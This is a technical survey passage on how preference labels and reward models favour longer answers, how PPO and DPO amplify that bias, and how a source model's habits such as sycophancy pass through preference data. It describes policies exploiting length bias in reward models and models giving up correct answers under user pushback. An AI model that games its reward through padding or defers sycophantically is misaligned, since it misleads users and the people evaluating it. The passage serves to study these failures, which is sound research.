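*PARIKSHA* (2024) found the opposite ordering. In its comparisons of answers in many languages, both people and AI judges slightly preferred the longer answer, and people's preference was slightly stronger. For the AI judges, the longer answer won around 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer. We can't conclude from these two papers that one kind of annotator is always more biased, because they used different answers, languages and judges, and *Judging the Judges* shows that results can depend heavily on which AI judge is used.

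The preference for longer answers can be large in some AI judging. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined how AI judges ranked medical answers. It compared answers to the same question under the same judge, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared in the list. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better in one dataset and up to 3 places better in another, which consists of conversations. Controlling for the model removes much of the confounding between length and quality, but an unusually long answer from a given model may also have contained more medical information.

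### It depends on what the user asked

Annotators' preference for longer answers probably depends on the request. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that only some requests call for length. They call "Explain to me like I'm five" a length-sensitive request, where users tend to want detail, and "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" a length-neutral one, where users want a direct answer.

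The general claim is surely right, but this part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Bu and colleagues divided the WebGPT data into length-sensitive and length-neutral parts by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. This sorts prompts by which answer won, so it can't also show that the prompt explains the result. A proper test would require classifying the prompts before seeing the labels. Even their first example is debatable, since a person who wants an explanation fit for a five-year-old might well want a short one.

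Data from four online forums, covering academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, offer better support. The correlation between answer length and people's ratings differed from forum to forum. This is a fairer test because the data are grouped by subject, without using the outcome, though visitors to a legal forum may differ from visitors to a baking forum in more ways than what they ask.

Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference rose smoothly with length for the Hawaii post and for an email to a professor, but was erratic for a comparison of smartphones when the two lengths were close. They also cite earlier work in which GPT-4 scored shorter summaries higher for faithfulness and coverage, mostly when it graded summaries one at a time. In *PARIKSHA*, the preference for the longer answer weakened once the difference in length passed 100 words. The paper suggests that the longest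 answers may have contained gibberish, because the models were weak in some of the languages.

People also choose the shorter answer often enough for researchers to build a test from such cases. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) started with about 140,000 human votes on Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. They kept votes that showed a clear preference on English, single-turn prompts that weren't about code. From these they took pairs in which the user chose the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times longer and had at least as much formatting. Their final set has 1,000 pairs.

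These pairs show that voters don't always pick the longer answer, but they can't be used to estimate how often people prefer the shorter one, because the selection removed every case in which the longer answer won. They would also be a poor basis for correcting a reward model to favor shorter answers, since a set containing only pairs in which the longer answer won would suggest the opposite.

### Should the correlation be zero?

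Saito and colleagues argue that a correlation between length and winning is not necessarily a defect. They borrow their measure from research on fairness, where the aim is often to stop a feature such as race or gender from affecting a decision, but they point out that a judge of answers should take verbosity into account. Yang and colleagues say something similar about law, where good work often needs space to deal with exceptions and competing interpretations. Someone who asked for a thorough memo is not mistaken in preferring the thorough one.

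When two answers have the same content, a good annotator shouldn't prefer the longer one, and should arguably penalise it a little because it takes longer to read. But a good annotator should also reward additional useful information, so length and preference could easily be positively correlated over a whole dataset.

But the defence of length works only if people notice the extra content, and they don't always. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public arena for comparing models in French, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting and may go by length, tone or formatting instead. It adds that this is hard to separate from genuine preference.

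*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) studied answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer but not correspondingly better on the safety-critical parts of a marking scheme. A longer answer might be clearer or kinder, which the safety items wouldn't measure. Even so, a developer who trained on those preferences to get safe medical advice would be rewarding the wrong qualities.

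People usually prefer the longer answer. The preference is modest across the broad human-labelled datasets, where they chose the longer answer 56% to 60% of the time, but it reaches about two-thirds or more when one answer is much longer or was written to be better. It varies with the request and can reverse. None of the human studies here added only filler while holding the content fixed, so they can't show how much of the preference is bias. Tests that padded answers in this way for AI judges found length bias in some models, and either no bias or a bias against longer answers in others.

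Annotators could also be biased toward length even if they chose the longer answer half the time. Suppose a model's longer answers are mostly rambling, and careful readers would choose them only 40% of the time. Annotators who choose them 50% of the time are overvaluing length, even though their choices show no correlation with it.

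## How does a small lean towards length become much longer answers?

Even when annotators pick the longer answer only 56% to 60% of the time, models trained on their labels often write far longer answers than before, in some experiments twice as long. During training, the policy can keep lengthening its answers until the extra reward no longer outweighs the KL penalty.

### The arithmetic of amplification

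Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality plus a fixed amount for each token:

r(y) = q(y) + a · L(y)

Here q is quality, L is length in tokens, and a is the reward for one extra token. Suppose also that, among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, length is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ² and is independent of quality.

In the exact solution for the optimal policy, the factor exp(r/β) now splits into exp(q/β) times exp(aL/β). Because quality is independent of length, the first factor changes which answers the policy favours at each length but not how often each length occurs. The new probability of length L is therefore proportional to

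exp( −(L − μ)² / 2σ² ) · exp( aL / β )

Completing the square in the exponent gives another normal distribution, with the same variance and a mean of

μ + aσ² / β

So the average answer gets longer by aσ²/β. A stronger lean a or a smaller β increases this growth. The variance σ² matters because the optimal policy only reweights answers that the reference policy already gives. If those answers all had the same length, the average length could not grow.

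Suppose that an answer 100 tokens longer than another of equal quality wins 60% of comparisons. That is the score difference of 0.405 from the earlier example, so a is 0.00405 per token. If σ is 80 tokens, aσ² is about 26. With the same labels, the average answer then grows by about 26 tokens at β = 1 and about 259 tokens at β = 0.1.

A rise of 259 tokens is 3.2 standard deviations. Only about one in 1,700 of the reference policy's answers would be that long, so a reward model trained on pairs from the reference policy would have hardly any answers of that length in its training data. The KL divergence for such a shift is the square of the rise divided by twice the variance, or about 5.3. OpenAI's best-of-256 summaries had a KL divergence of 4.5 from the supervised model, so 5.3 isn't extreme.

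In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) generalize this result to several features at once. They also point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. We therefore can't tell whether a β of 0.1 is small or large without knowing how widely the reward model's scores are spread. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce policies with very different answer lengths.

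### Where the formula breaks down

Real answer lengths aren't normally distributed, and for skewed lengths the normal formula can badly understate the effect. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chosen answers in Anthropic's dialogue data average about 80 tokens but have a median of 57, because a few are very long. A simple model of this skew is a policy with the same small chance of stopping after every token, which gives roughly exponential lengths. With the same 80-token standard deviation, average length then rises by 38 tokens at β = 1, instead of the 26 given by the normal formula. Below β = 0.324 there is no finite average, because the reward for each extra token outweighs the falling probability of getting that far, and only a limit on answer length stops the growth.

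Quality and length are also correlated, since longer answers often contain more useful information. If the two are jointly normal, the rise in length has a second term, the covariance of quality and length divided by β. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of one reward unit and a correlation of 0.3 with length. The covariance is then 24, which adds 24 tokens at β = 1, almost as much as the lean adds. This growth would occur even if a were zero. Optimizing for quality can therefore make answers longer, so growth alone doesn't prove that the reward model has a length bias.

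The formula also describes the optimum, and real training usually stops well before it. How far short it stops is an empirical question.

### What PPO learned in three settings

In the founding study of this problem, Singhal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of the three sets of pairs described in the previous section (WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD), then used PPO to train an SFT version of Llama 7B against each reward model. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared the results on 500 held-out prompts.

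| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over the SFT model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
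| Win rate of PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Answers got longer in every setting. The growth on WebGPT and Stack Exchange might have been larger without the 256-token limit on answers, because average lengths there ended up close to it.

On WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. (Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation within each set, so differences between prompts don't affect it.) These figures are compatible because a reward model that had learned nothing except length would have a correlation of 1 with it, even if length predicted only 55.7% of the labels. Human choices contain a lot of noise, which a reward model's scores leave out. A weak but consistent pattern in the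 labels can therefore make up most of what the reward model learns, especially if it learns little else. The WebGPT reward model was only about six percentage points more accurate than the rule "always pick the longer answer".

### Comparing answers of equal length

PPO raised the average reward everywhere, but this could have come from better answers or just from longer ones. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers.

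On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, few answers from before and after PPO fell in the same length band, so those comparisons are less reliable. A second set of runs with three times the KL penalty kept answers closer to their starting lengths. The shares remaining at equal length were then 15%, 57% and 19%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the small overlap. Stack Exchange may be an exception because its answers were already long and had little room to grow, or because technical answers have more features besides length for a reward model to learn.

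This method also attributes to length the effects of anything that usually accompanies it. In one published example, the question is which mixture a strong magnet can separate. Before PPO, the model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups without explanation. Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and discussed the other options in a long paragraph. If long answers already tended to score well before PPO, the method would count much of this improvement as a gain from length. In another example, a user asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The model's answer grew from one sentence about muscle memory to seven, including the suggestion that some people simply choose to stay in one position. Both changes could raise the reward, but only the first clearly improves the answer.

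### Rewarding length alone

The most surprising experiment replaced the learned reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

This reward peaks when an answer reaches a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. The policies trained on it beat the SFT model about as often as those trained on real preference data. With 500 prompts, the one- or two-point differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

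A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators could fully explain the results on Stack Exchange, where picking the longest of eight SFT answers worked almost as well as training on length. It doesn't explain the results on WebGPT, where the longest of eight averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length must have changed something about the answers besides their length.

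Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains how a reward as crude as length could produce a policy that judges prefer. A policy can easily make an answer longer by repeating itself, but the penalty discourages this because repetitive text is unlikely under the SFT model. The policy may then have to add description instead, which judges like. Removing the penalty produced longer answers that won less often on WebGPT (167 tokens, 53%) and RLCD (163 tokens, 51%), which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Since such a crude reward can produce a policy that judges prefer, a win over the SFT model is weak evidence that a reward model has learned much about quality.

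### Tracing the problem to the reward model

PPO itself could in principle have caused the growth. Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to it, such as a stronger KL penalty and leaving long outputs out of the updates. Answers were still longer than the SFT model's in every run that trained successfully, and length still accounted for a similar share of the gain.

These runs also give a rough test of the formula. Tripling the KL coefficient is like tripling β, so it should cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT, growth fell by more than that, from 130 tokens to 20. On Stack Exchange it only fell from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The formula predicts the direction of the change correctly in two of the three settings but predicts its size poorly, as we'd expect if training stopped after 150 to 200 steps without reaching the optimum.

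Singhal and colleagues ran a better test of PPO's role, using a reward model that tended to score shorter answers higher. They trained it on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, where a brief refusal is often the safest answer. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and training with PPO against this model did not make answers longer. The growth in the other runs therefore came mostly from the reward models.

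An imbalance in the data is one reason those reward models learned so much about length, but it can't be the only one. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the RLCD pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the new reward model's correlation with length was still 0.62. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

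They then followed each training pair over several passes through the data and recorded how far the reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. For most pairs, this gap stayed near zero, so the model was hardly learning from them. Where the gap was large, the model usually favoured the longer answer, both when it ranked the pair correctly and when it ranked it wrongly. They suggest that a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer was chosen has a disproportionate effect on training.

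This explanation fits the pattern but is probably incomplete. If the easy pairs were responsible for the correlation, it should have mostly disappeared in reward models trained only on the low-confidence half of the data. It fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack Exchange, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD.

### How length enters DPO

DPO also makes answers longer, even though it has no separate reward model. In the same three settings, it raised the average length from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

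Park and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on Anthropic's dialogues and on OpenAI's Reddit summaries. In the dialogues, the chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. Although these gaps are only about three or four tokens, the trained models' answers were about twice as long as the answers in the data, and many were longer than almost anything in the training pairs. A smaller β gave longer answers, as the formula predicts.

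On the dialogue data, this growth came early, with answers almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of the first epoch. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked then, and further training only increased the length and the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which GPT-4 rates more highly, and then fails to learn the subtler features of good answers. Length doesn't have to grow with divergence, though, as the two were only weakly correlated across their runs, some of which also penalised length.

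One route by which length can enter DPO follows from the implicit reward. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

r̂(y) = β · Σ log( π(token) / π_ref(token) )

where the sum runs over the tokens in the answer and each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. In other words, the implicit reward is β times the number of tokens times the average log-ratio per token.

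Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-ratio to an average of 0.05 per token in both answers of a pair. A chosen answer of 200 tokens then has an implicit reward of 1.0, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has 0.5. These rewards imply a 62% chance that the longer answer is preferred, even though both answers have the same average log-ratio per token. DPO can therefore reduce its loss on this pair without learning anything about what made the chosen answer better.

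Summing log-ratios over tokens can also give the longer answer a lower implicit reward. DPO often lowers the probabilities of both answers, and if the average log-ratio per token is −0.05 for each, the longer answer has the more negative sum. If the longer answer is the preferred one, the model then appears to rank the pair wrongly, so the pair gets a larger gradient. The sum therefore makes DPO sensitive to length, but it doesn't by itself guarantee longer answers. Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier method, SamPO, that addresses this dependence by normalising per token.

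### Does the implicit reward favour long answers?

Park and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on answers unlike those in the training data. They found that length predicted a DPO model's implicit reward weakly or not at all on the training pairs, but explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the model's own answers (a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68). They conclude that the implicit reward is reasonable on familiar answers but biased towards length on unfamiliar ones, and that the policy exploits this.

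It makes sense that DPO would go wrong on answers unlike those in its training data. If no training pair contains a 300-token answer, the model can't learn from the labels that 300 tokens is too many, and standard DPO doesn't sample new answers during training to have them judged.

But the regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the correlation follows from how implicit reward is calculated. When a policy writes an answer, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the total tends to grow with length. For example, a policy that differs from its reference only in using American instead of British spelling has no preference for length, but its longer answers would have higher implicit rewards on average because they contain more of the changed words. On the training pairs, which the policy didn't write, the expected log-ratio can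 have either sign, so the total doesn't automatically tend to grow with length.

Park and colleagues' main observation, that DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in its data, doesn't depend on this regression. It is still uncertain how much of that growth came from poor generalisation to longer answers. A fairer comparison would measure the average log-ratio per token, or check whether the implicit reward ranks a long answer above a short one when neither came from the trained policy.

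### The reward curve flattens

The formula assumes that every extra token earns the same reward. Zhao and colleagues tested this on reward models they had built from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B using Anthropic's dialogues. They trained a small network to predict the reward from an answer's length alone, without assuming any particular shape for the relationship.

The reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened sharply and in some cases fell slightly. A length bias measured on short answers would therefore overstate the effect on long ones. The flat part is probably less certain than the steep part, since most answers in this dataset have fewer than 100 tokens.

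The bias was still strong enough to cause many errors. The Qwen reward model agreed with the annotator's choice 81% of the time when that was the longer answer, and 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. For Gemma the figures were 81% and 48%, so it did slightly worse than chance when the annotator preferred the shorter answer.

Best-of-8 selection with these reward models gave fairly moderate average lengths, 148 tokens for Qwen and 179 for Gemma. When Zhao and colleagues used the same reward models to label 8,000 pairs and then trained on them with DPO, the answers averaged 254 and 267 tokens. This is more growth than the flattening curve would suggest, since tokens beyond the hundredth add almost nothing to the reward.

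The two methods aren't equally strong, because best-of-8 can only choose among answers that the SFT model already produces. DPO also never uses the reward model to score the long answers that the policy is learning to write. The reward model affects training only through its labels on the original pairs, so a flat curve at 250 tokens may do little to stop the policy's answers from getting longer.

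### Newer reward models

Singhal and colleagues' correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 come from reward models trained in 2023, and the best public models no longer show correlations that high. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested four recent reward models near the top of a standard leaderboard and an older one based on DeBERTa. They gave each model 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of typical user requests. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length had an average absolute value of only 0.10. On primary-school maths problems, it was 0.076.

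Other recent figures are higher, but they pool answers to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.316 across five reward models on AlpacaEval, and *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports 0.31 for 5,000 prompts with five answers each. A request for an essay may produce longer and higher-scoring answers than a request for the name of a capital city. This would raise the pooled correlation without giving a policy any reason to lengthen its answer to either request. The within-prompt figure is closer to what Singhal and colleagues measured and to what a policy can exploit. The comparison is still approximate, because the prompts and the models that wrote the answers also differ.

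Another figure in *PIKA* does compare answers to the same prompt. The reward model chose the longest of the five answers for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. The chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones on average. These answers are about 1,300 tokens long, and given the flattening that Zhao and colleagues found, we'd also expect a weak relationship at that length.

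Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. Fein and colleagues took maths problems and generated a concise correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. Padding should not change how often an unbiased reward model prefers the correct solution to the incorrect one. The old DeBERTa model favoured the padded solutions, although it barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones at normal length. Several of the newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded, sometimes preferring the concise incorrect one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers.

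Skywork-Llama-8B, one of these newer models, gave scores that correlated positively with length (0.27) on a broad benchmark, yet Fein and colleagues count it among the models that penalise verbosity too heavily. The two results may differ because longer answers are often better on the benchmark, whereas the extra words in the maths test added nothing.

Training against this reward model doesn't seem to cause runaway growth in answer length. Lamparth and colleagues used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps at β = 0.02. Without any length penalty, the trained model's answers averaged 204 tokens. The lean in the worked example would have added about 1,300 tokens at that β. The example's numbers don't carry over exactly, because the reward scale is different and training may have stopped well before the optimum, but such a large gap is consistent with a reward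 model that rewards length only weakly.

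## When does a label record a change of model instead of a better answer?

When a later checkpoint usually beats an earlier one, everything that training changed between them predicts the label. This whole change, good and bad, is the optimisation shift. It is a confounder because it affects both the label and features such as length. If the later checkpoint wins more often and also writes longer responses, the labels can favour length even when no annotator cares about it.

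### Labels that follow the source

The effect is easiest to calculate when there is no annotator. Suppose model C writes every chosen answer and model R writes every rejected one, as in the strong–weak pairs described earlier. Suppose also that a yes/no feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share p of C's answers and a share q of R's. Someone who sees only whether each answer has a list guesses that the one with the list was chosen, and tosses a coin if both or neither have one. This guess is right with probability 1/2 + (p − q)/2.

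*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* works this out. The guess is right whenever only C's answer has a list, which has probability p(1 − q), and in half of the ties:

accuracy = p(1 − q) + ½[ pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ] = ½ + (p − q)/2

If R uses lists more often than C, the guesser should pick the answer without one, so in general the accuracy is ½ + |p − q|/2. If 80% of C's answers and 30% of R's contain lists, the accuracy is 75%. The paper assumes that the two models write independently, but the result holds without this assumption. The accuracy depends only on how often just C's answer has a list minus how often just R's does, and that difference is always p − q.

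The formula doesn't include the quality of the answers or the number of pairs. A million pairs from the same two models have the same gap as a thousand, and the larger dataset only makes the pattern easier to learn.

A small overall gap doesn't rule out a problem either, because gaps in different subjects can cancel out. Suppose C uses lists 40 percentage points more often than R on coding prompts and 40 points less often on maths prompts, with equally many of each. Over the whole dataset, lists don't help distinguish C from R. But a model can tell code from maths, and using a separate rule for each subject would correctly identify C 70% of the time.

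Drawing the two models from a pool for each prompt replaces p − q with its average over many model pairs, so the quirks of individual models can cancel out. The average gap disappears if the judge selects answers only for quality and the feature is unrelated to quality, but it remains if stronger models generally write longer answers.

### From two models to two training stages

In human-labelled cross-stage pairs, the later stage doesn't always win. The formula extends to this case, though the extension is only an illustration and not a published result. Let w be the share of comparisons that the later stage wins, and let p and q be the feature's rates in the later and earlier stages. Assume that, once we know which stage wrote each answer, the feature has no further influence on which one wins. Picking the answer with the feature then matches the label with

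accuracy = w[ ½ + (p − q)/2 ] + (1 − w)[ ½ − (p − q)/2 ] = ½ + (2w − 1)(p − q)/2

Suppose 80% of the later stage's answers are long, compared with 30% of the earlier stage's, and the later stage wins 75% of comparisons even though annotators ignore length. Length alone then predicts 62.5% of the labels. This is higher than the 56% to 60% in the broad human-labelled datasets, so the correlation in those datasets could arise without any annotator preferring long answers.

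If the two stages generate answers independently, exactly one answer is long in 62% of the pairs. The long answer is the later stage's in 56% of all pairs and the earlier stage's in 6%. It wins 75% of the time when it comes from the later stage and 25% when it comes from the earlier one, so it wins about 70% of these pairs combined.

The effect grows with w, the rate at which the later stage wins. Length doesn't predict the label if training achieved nothing and the later stage wins half the time, while the formula is the same as for two fixed sources if the later stage always wins. The labels are therefore most misleading about whatever else changed during a round of training when that round succeeds.

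The next training round can then make long answers even more common. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% win share corresponds to a score difference of about 0.86. If a reward model learns only this difference and the later stage is the reference policy, the share of long answers rises from 80% to 90% under the optimal policy at β = 1, and to nearly 100% at β = 0.1. Length would add nothing here to a reward model that could measure accuracy perfectly, but real reward models can't, and length is much easier to detect than a factual error.

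Adding more checkpoints probably helps less than adding unrelated models. Models from different developers have different quirks, which can cancel out. Successive checkpoints of one model may all have moved in the same direction, and then their gaps won't cancel out.

### The same labels from a real preference for length

Now suppose the annotators care only about length. When exactly one of the two answers is long, they pick it 70% of the time, and otherwise they choose at random. The stages generate answers as before.

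In both cases, the long answer wins 70% of the pairs that contain exactly one long answer. Lengths and labels alone therefore can't distinguish the first case, where training improved the model, from the second, where it only made the answers longer. Knowing which stage each answer came from helps a lot.

| | Annotators respond to something else that improved | Annotators respond only to length |
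|---|---|---|
| Long answer wins, when exactly one is long | 70% | 70% |
| Later stage wins, over all pairs | 75% | 60% |
| Later stage wins, when both are long or both are short | 75% | 50% |
| Earlier stage wins, when only its answer is long | 25% | 70% |

The last row is the most informative, but it covers only 6% of the pairs, or 600 in a dataset of 10,000. Real annotators may respond to both length and accuracy, which would put the results between the two columns.

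This comparison is possible only because each stage produces both long and short answers. If the later stage always opened with a friendly sentence and the earlier stage never did, we couldn't tell from these labels whether annotators liked the opening or the accuracy that came with it. Ruling out length doesn't show that the answers improved, because some other habit of the later stage could explain its wins.

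### One pair of models against a judged pool

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested how fixed sources for the chosen and rejected answers affect training. The researchers started with a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. The answers in that dataset came from many models, and an AI judge labelled them. The researchers kept the prompts, generated new answers with one pair of models at a time, and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. They then trained the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B with DPO on each version of the data.

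| Source of the pairs | Chosen answer is longer | Median length gap, in characters | Average change over four benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models with an AI judge | 55.3% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B over Qwen3 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% | 0 | −0.88 |
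| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 1B | 43.8% | −8 | −0.44 |

The five single pairs lowered the average score by 0.14 points, while the judged pool raised it by 4.80. Length alone can't explain this difference. The Qwen pairs had large length gaps but gave small gains, and scores fell with the OLMo pairs even though the chosen answer was longer in under half of them. The researchers also used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its token count, which should reduce the advantage of long answers.

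They therefore looked at formatting. On primary-school maths problems, they recorded eleven features of each answer other than length, such as bold text and a row of hash signs before the result. They then used a simple classifier on these features to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so 50% is guessing. The AUROC was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. One of the two was an OLMo pair with hardly any length gap.

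DPO also learned to rank the single-pair data about 27% more accurately than the judged data, without a matching improvement on benchmarks. This is what we'd expect if the policy had learned to distinguish answers by which model wrote them. The researchers didn't test the link directly by removing the style features and retraining, which they considered impractical because the relevant features vary by subject.

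They tested the idea indirectly by drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, and treating the answer from the model with the better benchmark scores as the winner. Compared with the average single pair, this raised the average gain for three of the four models they trained, from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B, 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B, and 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5 4B. These increases closed between a sixth and two-fifths of the gap to the judged pool. For Mistral 7B, the gain fell from 0.14 to 0.06.

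But the nine models also differed from those in the single pairs, so variety wasn't the only thing that changed. A fairer comparison in the same paper uses a mix of only the models from the earlier pairs. The average gains were 0.79 points for Qwen2 1.5B, 1.21 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.11 for Qwen1.5 4B and 0.49 for Mistral 7B, so mixing alone seems to help a little in most cases. The rest of the improvement may come from better-chosen models.

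These experiments compare models of different sizes, not different training stages. Two checkpoints of one model probably differ less than a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and human labelers would not always prefer responses from the same source. The experiments support the mechanism but don't measure how strong it is in data that compares responses from different training stages.

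### A habit that the pairs don't show

The most direct evidence that a source's habits can pass through labels concerns sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that they answered correctly, then measured how often the models switched to a wrong answer when the user objected in one of eleven ways. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Instruct, the rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after DPO.

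The DPO data contains almost nothing that would directly teach a model to give in to false claims. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. A search found 11 examples in which the user corrects the model on a fact, and the model doesn't give in to a false claim in any of them.

The habit seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. About half of the data consists of the strong–weak pairs described earlier, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers, and it switches its answer 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training on that half alone gave a switching rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that Qwen3 0.6B's answers were always preferred, the rate was 0.6%. This is strong evidence because the swap changed only the direction of the preference, not the prompts or the source models.

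They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of source models. The log ratio of the two sources' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. This fits the DPO formula given earlier for strong–weak pairs, which depends on the same kind of ratio. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected answers matters.

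The judged half of the Olmo 3 data also increased sycophancy, but by much less. Its chosen answers came from several models, so no single model's tendencies dominated. Filtering out as many as 60,000 bad examples had little effect on sycophancy, which suggests that each one contributes a small amount.

If a later checkpoint is more sycophantic than an earlier one and usually wins, a model trained on those labels could become more sycophantic in the same way. The effect should be weaker when the later checkpoint wins 75% of comparisons instead of all of them. None of these experiments used human labels to compare two checkpoints of one model, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown.

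### Reward models that recognise their sources

When annotators consistently prefer some models to others, a reward model can predict their labels better by learning to recognize which model wrote an answer. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* using PRISM, a dataset in which people rated answers from 21 models. They trained reward models on 25 random subsets of the data, with each pair of answers included in 20 subsets and left out of five. They could then compare how well the reward models predicted a person's choice when it was in the training data and when it was not.

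The identity of the model that wrote each answer was the strongest determinant of the reward models' performance on PRISM. The reward models' input did not include this identity, so they must have inferred something about it from the text. They did especially badly on unseen pairs in which the person had rejected an answer from a generally well-liked model. After training on those pairs they did much better, which suggests that they had memorised the exceptions to a general rule about which models were good.

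The rule is not necessarily wrong, since people also tended to prefer the models that the reward models favoured, and a good model's answer is more likely to be good. But if the policy learns to write like such a model without being as accurate, the reward model may score its answers as if they were equally good.

Verhoeven and colleagues found a similar pattern with length. On unseen pairs, the reward models relied heavily on the rule that longer and more complex answers are better, and they had to memorise the exceptions. In some of the pairs that they could predict only after training on them, the chosen answer was a single word. These results are associations, not causal estimates, because they come from a second model that predicted the reward models' performance from features of the answers. Each pair was also absent from only five training runs.

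Some of this sensitivity to sources remains in the best public reward models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers and measured how probable each one was under a given language model, compared with its typical probability under nine others. An answer that is unusually probable under Qwen, for example, counts as having a Qwen-like style. They correlated this measure with the rewards from five reward models. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of particular models.

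Those larger correlations correspond to between 4% and 16% of the variation in how the answers rank. This isn't all bias, because a strong language model may give relatively high probability to answers that are better. Fein and colleagues found no simple way to remove the bias, which they consider, like sycophancy, too entangled with useful signals.

A reward model may also favour relatives of the language model it was built from. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Fein and colleagues, found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average. If developers build each new reward model from the latest checkpoint, that checkpoint's answers could gain a small advantage unrelated to the labels. But the finding concerns families of models, and applying it to neighbouring checkpoints is a guess.

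Using an unrelated reward model to avoid the problem can lead to poor training results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3's SFT model with PPO. Reward models built from a different starting model than the policy's often gave poor results, even when they scored well on the benchmark. It is unclear how much of this comes from sensitivity to style, but it gives developers a practical reason to keep the reward model and the policy closely related.

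### Why such pairs can still teach

A dataset with fixed sources can still be useful. If one model is better than another, the differences between them include whatever makes it better, and a model trained on the dataset can learn this along with the quirks, as delta learning requires.

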